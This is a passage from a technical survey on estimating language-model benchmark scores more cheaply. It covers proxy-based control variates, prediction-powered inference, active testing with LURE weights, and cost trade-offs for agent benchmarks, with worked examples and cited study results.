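Zeng and Papailiopoulos fit a second predictor to identify risky predictions in advance. It estimates each prediction's error from the amount of data behind it and the disagreement between several methods. For the 20% of predictions with the lowest estimated error, the median actual error was 1.83 points, compared with 4.6 overall. These estimates are useful for deciding which benchmarks to run first. However, the second predictor is also fitted to past models, so it can underestimate the error for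 a new model whose scores don't follow the old pattern.

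## Using a proxy to reduce how many questions the target must answer

A fitted predictor can be far off for a model unlike those it was fitted to. To avoid depending on one, developers can have the target answer a random sample of the benchmark's questions and use a proxy only to make the estimate more precise. This estimate is unbiased even with a poor proxy, meaning that over many samples it averages out to the target's true score.

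### Paired correction

In the simplest design, the proxy answers every question and the target answers a random sample. The estimate is

proxy's score on all questions + (target's score on the sample − proxy's score on the sample).

Suppose a proxy scores 65% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions. On a sample of 100 of them, the target scores 66% and the proxy 60%. Adding this 6-point difference to the proxy's full score gives an estimate of 71% for the target on the whole benchmark. The estimate is higher than the target's 66% because the proxy did worse on the sample than on the whole benchmark, which suggests that the sample was hard. A proxy that got every question wrong would leave the 66% unchanged.

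The precision depends on how strongly the two models' results correlate from question to question. For n sampled questions,

variance = (V_T + V_P − 2ρ × √(V_T × V_P)) / n,

where ρ is the correlation and V is a × (1 − a) for a model with accuracy a. If the target's true accuracy is 0.70, the proxy's is 0.65 and ρ is 0.6, then V_T is 0.21, V_P is 0.2275 and the expression in brackets is 0.175. The variance is about 17% lower than without the proxy.

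This plain correction can also do harm. In the example, it increases the variance if the correlation is below 0.52, and with no correlation at all the variance more than doubles. A weight λ on the correction solves this:

estimate = target's score on the sample + λ × (proxy's score on all questions − proxy's score on the sample).

With λ = 1, the estimate is the plain correction, and with λ = 0, it doesn't use the proxy. The best value is ρ × √(V_T / V_P), or 0.58 here, which gives an estimate of 66 + 0.58 × 5 = 68.9%. This value makes the variance 1 − ρ² times what it would be without the proxy, a reduction of 36%.

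| Method | Variance per question | Standard error with 100 questions (points) | Random questions needed for the same precision without a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 0.210 | 4.6 | 100 |
| Plain correction | 0.175 | 4.2 | 120 |
| Best weight | 0.134 | 3.7 | 156 |

Statisticians call the proxy's result a control variate, which is a quantity with a known average that helps remove noise from an estimate of another quantity. The AIPW method in the last section has the same form, but it uses predictions fitted to past models instead of a proxy's answers.

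The proxy reduces the variance by a fraction ρ², so a weak correlation helps very little. A ρ of 0.3 reduces the variance by 9%, while a ρ of 0.9 reduces it by 81%. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that some correlation is likely even between unrelated models, because models tend to agree on which questions are easy.

Compressed copies make excellent proxies. In the counts by Blagojevich and Sunderland, Cloudflare's 27B model and its 4-bit GGUF copy differed on only 2.8% of questions, with one right and the other wrong. If the original gets 80% right, plain correction with this copy reduces the variance by about 83%, so asking the original 100 questions gives about the same precision as asking it 580 without correction.

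### Prediction-powered inference

The same estimator has become popular under the name prediction-powered inference (PPI), and the version with a weight is called PPI++. In many applications to language models, the proxy is an AI judge that substitutes for human graders. The target answers every question, the judge grades all the answers, and people grade a sample. This reduces the amount of human grading but not the number of questions the target must answer.

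*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) uses this method to estimate how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. An off-the-shelf AI judge reduced the number of human ratings needed for the same precision by up to 12.2%, and a judge fine-tuned on earlier human ratings reduced it by up to 24.8%. By the ρ² rule, these reductions correspond to correlations of only about 0.35 and 0.50 between the judge and the human raters.

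They calculated the weight from the same ratings as the estimate, which is common practice but introduces a slight bias. Zhou and colleagues found this bias negligible in their experiments, and choosing the weight in advance avoids it.

*Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026) applies control variates to mathematical reasoning, using signals from the target and from auxiliary models. Researchers can estimate each signal's average as precisely as they need by drawing more samples.

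*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) simulates a biased proxy that gives a rate of 50% when the true rate is 55%. Intervals based on the proxy alone almost never contained the true rate. Intervals corrected with human labels should contain it 90% of the time, and they did so about 90% of the time at every correlation between proxy and labels from 0.1 to 0.9. The correlation affected only the width of the corrected intervals. With 500 human labels and a correlation of 0.9, the estimate was as precise as one from about 1,100 labels without the proxy. With a correlation of 0.1, the proxy added almost no precision.

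The gain at 0.9 would have been larger if the proxy had graded more than 1,000 additional cases, because the proxy's average was an estimate. On a fixed benchmark where the proxy answers every question, its average is exact.

### Active testing

Paired correction leaves the choice of questions to chance. Active testing uses the proxy, or surrogate, to choose them. *Active Testing* (2021) introduced the method for cases where people have to supply the correct answers, or labels, at some expense. The original version keeps updating the surrogate as labels arrive, which is impractical for a large language model. Berrada and colleagues made the method cheaper. Their version works as follows:

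1. Put a few labelled questions into a language model's prompt as examples (50 for most tasks) and use this model, unchanged from then on, as the surrogate.
2. Run both the surrogate and the target on every question, and record the probabilities they give to the possible answers.
3. Calculate an expected loss for each question. This is the target's loss for each possible answer, weighted by the surrogate's probability that the answer is correct.
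4. Draw questions at random, without repeats, with chances proportional to their expected loss, and have people label them.
5. Average the target's losses on these questions, with weights that compensate for the uneven chances.

For example, suppose the surrogate is 90% sure that a film review is positive. If the target gives "positive" a probability of 0.8, the expected loss is 0.36 nats. If the target gives it 0.1, the expected loss is 2.08 nats. The method is nearly six times as likely to draw the review in the second case, so it mainly favors questions on which the two models disagree.

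#### Why the estimate stays unbiased

The weights come from the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE. For the m-th of M questions drawn from a pool of N,

weight = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1),

where q is the chance that the question had of being drawn at that point. If all remaining questions have equal chances, every weight is 1. With M = 100 and N = 1,000, a first question that was twice as likely as average has a weight of 0.55, and one that was half as likely has a weight of 1.90.

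The simplest case is a single draw from two questions. Suppose the target's loss is 3 nats on question A and 1 nat on question B, so its true average is 2 nats. The loss on the drawn question is weighted by 1 / (2q), where q is the probability of drawing that question.

| Surrogate | Chance of drawing A | Estimate if A | Estimate if B | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 75% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
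| Uninformative | 50% | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Misleading | 25% | 6 | 0.67 | 2 |

In every row, the estimates average to the correct value. With the good surrogate, each question's chance of being drawn is proportional to its true loss, so every draw gives the exact answer. With the misleading surrogate, the estimates vary more than under plain random sampling.

Questions must be drawn at random, because always taking the one with the highest score would make LURE biased, as *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) notes. Every question also needs some chance of being drawn, so Berrada and colleagues raise any lower probability to one tenth of the uniform probability. No question's weight can then be much above ten.

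#### Results on language models

Berrada and colleagues tested Llama-2 7B and 70B, each with and without examples in its prompt. The surrogates were the same two models with examples, and Gemma-3 4B. The main tasks were classifying film reviews (SST-2), financial news, subjective sentences and hate speech. With the Llama surrogates, the median reduction in the squared error of the estimated risk, compared with random sampling, was 32% across tasks, targets, surrogates and numbers of labels up to 400. Squared error is normally inversely proportional to the number of labels, so random sampling would need about 47% more labels to match this.

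Results vary widely between targets, which the median does not show. The next table, calculated from the published errors for Llama-2 70B with 300 labels, includes MMLU, which the 32% figure excludes. A negative number means a lower squared error than with random sampling.

| Task | Target without examples, 7B surrogate | Target without examples, 70B surrogate | Target with examples, 7B surrogate | Target with examples, 70B surrogate |
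|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | −50% | −72% | −41% | −49% |
| SST-2 | −56% | −64% | −17% | +171% |
| Subjective sentences | −47% | −82% | +24% | −16% |
| Hate speech | −43% | −64% | 0% | −7% |
| MMLU | +16% | −9% | +40% | +25% |

A 7B surrogate, a tenth of the target's size, clearly works when Llama-2 70B is given no examples, but the target is then a poor classifier, with an accuracy of only 26% on financial news and 55% on subjective sentences. With examples, the target is 90% to 96% accurate on the four main tasks, and the surrogate helps on only two of them. This is probably because a good target's loss comes from a few confident mistakes, which a weaker surrogate can't identify. On subjective sentences, the expected losses computed from the surrogate had a correlation of −0.03 with the actual losses of the target with examples.

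A surrogate from another family can help, because its mistakes are less likely to coincide with the target's. On MMLU, Gemma-3 4B reduced the squared error by 22% when the 70B target was given no examples, but made almost no difference when the target was given examples. Gemma-3 1B scored close to chance on MMLU, and using it as a surrogate worked about as well as random sampling.

#### Wrong labels in SST-2

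The worst result in the table is for SST-2 with Llama-2 70B as both surrogate and target. Berrada and colleagues traced it to wrong labels. They found that 67% of the 136 questions on which the target's loss exceeded 3 nats were mislabeled. When they removed all 136, active testing worked again.

Wrong labels distort the estimate so much because both models confidently give the same, correct answer. The expected loss is very low, so the method rarely draws the question and gives it a large weight when it does. With 300 labels, one question with a loss of 5 nats and a weight of 10 adds 0.17 nats to the estimate, almost as much as the target's true risk on SST-2, which is about 0.18.

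Removing high-loss questions is risky as a general remedy because it also removes the target's worst real mistakes, about a third of the 136 in this case. It also requires labels for the whole pool.

#### Knowing how far to trust one run

A developer normally runs active testing once, so they can't see how much the estimate would vary between runs. Berrada and colleagues estimate this variation by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses from the one run. This gives intervals for the estimate's mean squared error, not for the target's risk. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 88% of the time, and about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels.

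Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, point out that this resampling treats dependent draws as independent, so the intervals have no theoretical guarantee. They derive intervals for the risk itself that are valid for large samples. They also combine active testing with a control variate by applying the LURE weights to the difference between each loss and a proxy's prediction of it. On two image-recognition datasets, ordinary active testing did worse than random sampling, while the combined method usually did better than both. They did not test the combined method on language models.

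#### Saving runs of the target

Standard active testing reduces the number of labels needed, but the target still has to process every question. It therefore doesn't help with a public benchmark, where the answer key already exists and running the target is the main expense.

Berrada and colleagues tried two ways of using the surrogate to choose which questions the target answers. They favour questions on which the surrogate itself is uncertain or, when an answer key is available, questions on which it has a high loss. The weights work as before. The method that uses the answer key gave smaller errors than random sampling on three of the four main tasks and about the same on financial news.

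*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) replaces the surrogate with a predictor fitted to earlier models' answers. The predictor estimates the chance that the new model will answer each question correctly, and is updated after every answer. The method mostly selects questions whose outcome is uncertain. Once the predictions have settled, a question with a predicted chance of 50% is about five times as likely to be selected as one with 99%. The estimated score is the average prediction plus a weighted correction from the real answers, so it is unbiased even if the predictor is poor.

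The predictor was fitted to about 2,200 models from a public leaderboard and tested on about 2,200 newer ones. On MMLU-Pro, 1,500 chosen questions gave intervals as narrow as 7,515 random ones would. When fitted predictors fail, it is usually on newer models, but the 95% intervals were about as reliable for the latest models as for earlier ones. The saving depends on having past results for the benchmark. When the only past results came from another benchmark, the best gain was equivalent to 32% more questions. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) extends the method to intervals that stay valid however often the developer checks them, so testing can stop as soon as the result is clear.

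Choosing questions helps most when failures are rare, because the model gets most randomly sampled questions right. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) samples questions with features that tend to make a model fail, and needs about a tenth as many runs as random sampling to estimate the failure rate precisely. For an ordinary score, a larger random sample may be enough. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that with 500 MMLU questions, random sampling matched a popular selection method, and both could reliably rank models two points apart.

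### Estimates based on simulated labels

The active surrogate estimator (ASE) relies on the surrogate's predictions without correcting them with real labels. It averages the expected losses from step 3 over the whole pool and uses real labels only to train the surrogate.

The surrogate's mistakes then directly affect the estimate. Suppose the target gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on every question, so its true loss is 0.11 nats. If the surrogate gives that answer a probability of only 0.8, ASE estimates the loss as 0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 2.303 = 0.54 nats, about five times the true value. More labels help only if they improve the surrogate, and they don't change the estimate at all if the surrogate is fixed.

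Berrada and colleagues tested ASE with fixed surrogates. It did well for Llama-2 70B on hate speech but was otherwise much worse than LURE. Fixed surrogates put ASE at a disadvantage because it was designed for a surrogate that keeps learning. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues updated the surrogate in their tests on tabular data, and ASE sometimes had the smallest error when there were very few labels. ASE may therefore be a reasonable choice for a first rough estimate if the surrogate is good.

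### Long answers and agent tasks

The tests of active testing on language models used only questions with one-token answers, for which the expected loss is a sum over two to four options. A long solution has too many possible versions to list, and its correctness usually depends on the final result. For long solutions, a surrogate would have to predict the chance that the target's solution is wrong, which Berrada and colleagues did not test.

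Generated answers also vary from run to run, which limits how many questions any proxy can save. Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Two thirds of the variance in single answers then comes from chance and one third from differences between questions. Even a proxy with exactly the target's chance of success on every question would therefore have a correlation of 0.33 with the target and save 11% of the questions. If the proxy's score on each question were averaged over many answers, the correlation would rise to 0.58 and the saving to 33%.

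Part of the budget may therefore be better used to repeat questions. Cheng, Du and colleagues do this without a proxy in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026). They had five recorded runs for each of 880 programming tasks and a budget of 1,100 runs. They used one run for every task and a second run for 220 tasks chosen at random. If the two runs rarely disagree, the unseen runs probably don't add much uncertainty. For 15 of 16 model configurations, the intervals were narrower on average than with 1,100 runs drawn at random, and the median reduction was 31%.

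For agents, the cost of the proxy matters too. Suppose a developer would otherwise run the target on 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and has a proxy whose results have a correlation of 0.6 with the target's. Paired correction reduces the 100 tasks to about 69. The saving is below 36% because 100 tasks are already a fifth of the benchmark. A full run with Claude 5 costs $715, so running 31 fewer tasks saves about $44. The proxy has to complete all 500 tasks, so it reduces the total cost only if it costs less than 9 cents per task. The method makes more sense if the proxy's results already exist or can be reused for many targets.

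Many benchmarks have results from past agents, but the best-known test of using them lacks the protection against bias. In *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, Johnson and Helm (2026) use a language model to summarise the record of what an agent did on each task. From these summaries, they predict the new agent's score with the distance method from the last section. They average this prediction with one from an item-response model, which estimates an agent's ability from the tasks it solved and how difficult those tasks were for earlier agents. The table shows the mean error in points when no agent in the fit used the same family of models as the new agent.

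| Benchmark | Random tasks run | Share of tasks solved | Item-response model | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 | 44.2 | 12.7 | 8.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 8.2 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1 | 39.6 | 13.7 | 12.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 20 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

The errors are low for so few tasks, but nothing corrects the prediction's bias, so the estimate could be misleading for an agent that works in a new way. With 20 tasks, the summaries also add little to the item-response model.

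An agent's score depends on both its model and its scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that predicted scores became less accurate when the scaffold changed, but predicted rankings remained reliable. Running only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and mostly preserved the ranking. The share of these tasks that an agent solves does not estimate its full score, because the subset leaves out the easy and the very hard tasks.

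Adding tasks helps little if the uncertainty comes from the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates that when a benchmark covers few scaffolds, adding even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of its model ranking by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing the target with a second scaffold would then help a developer more than looking for a better proxy.
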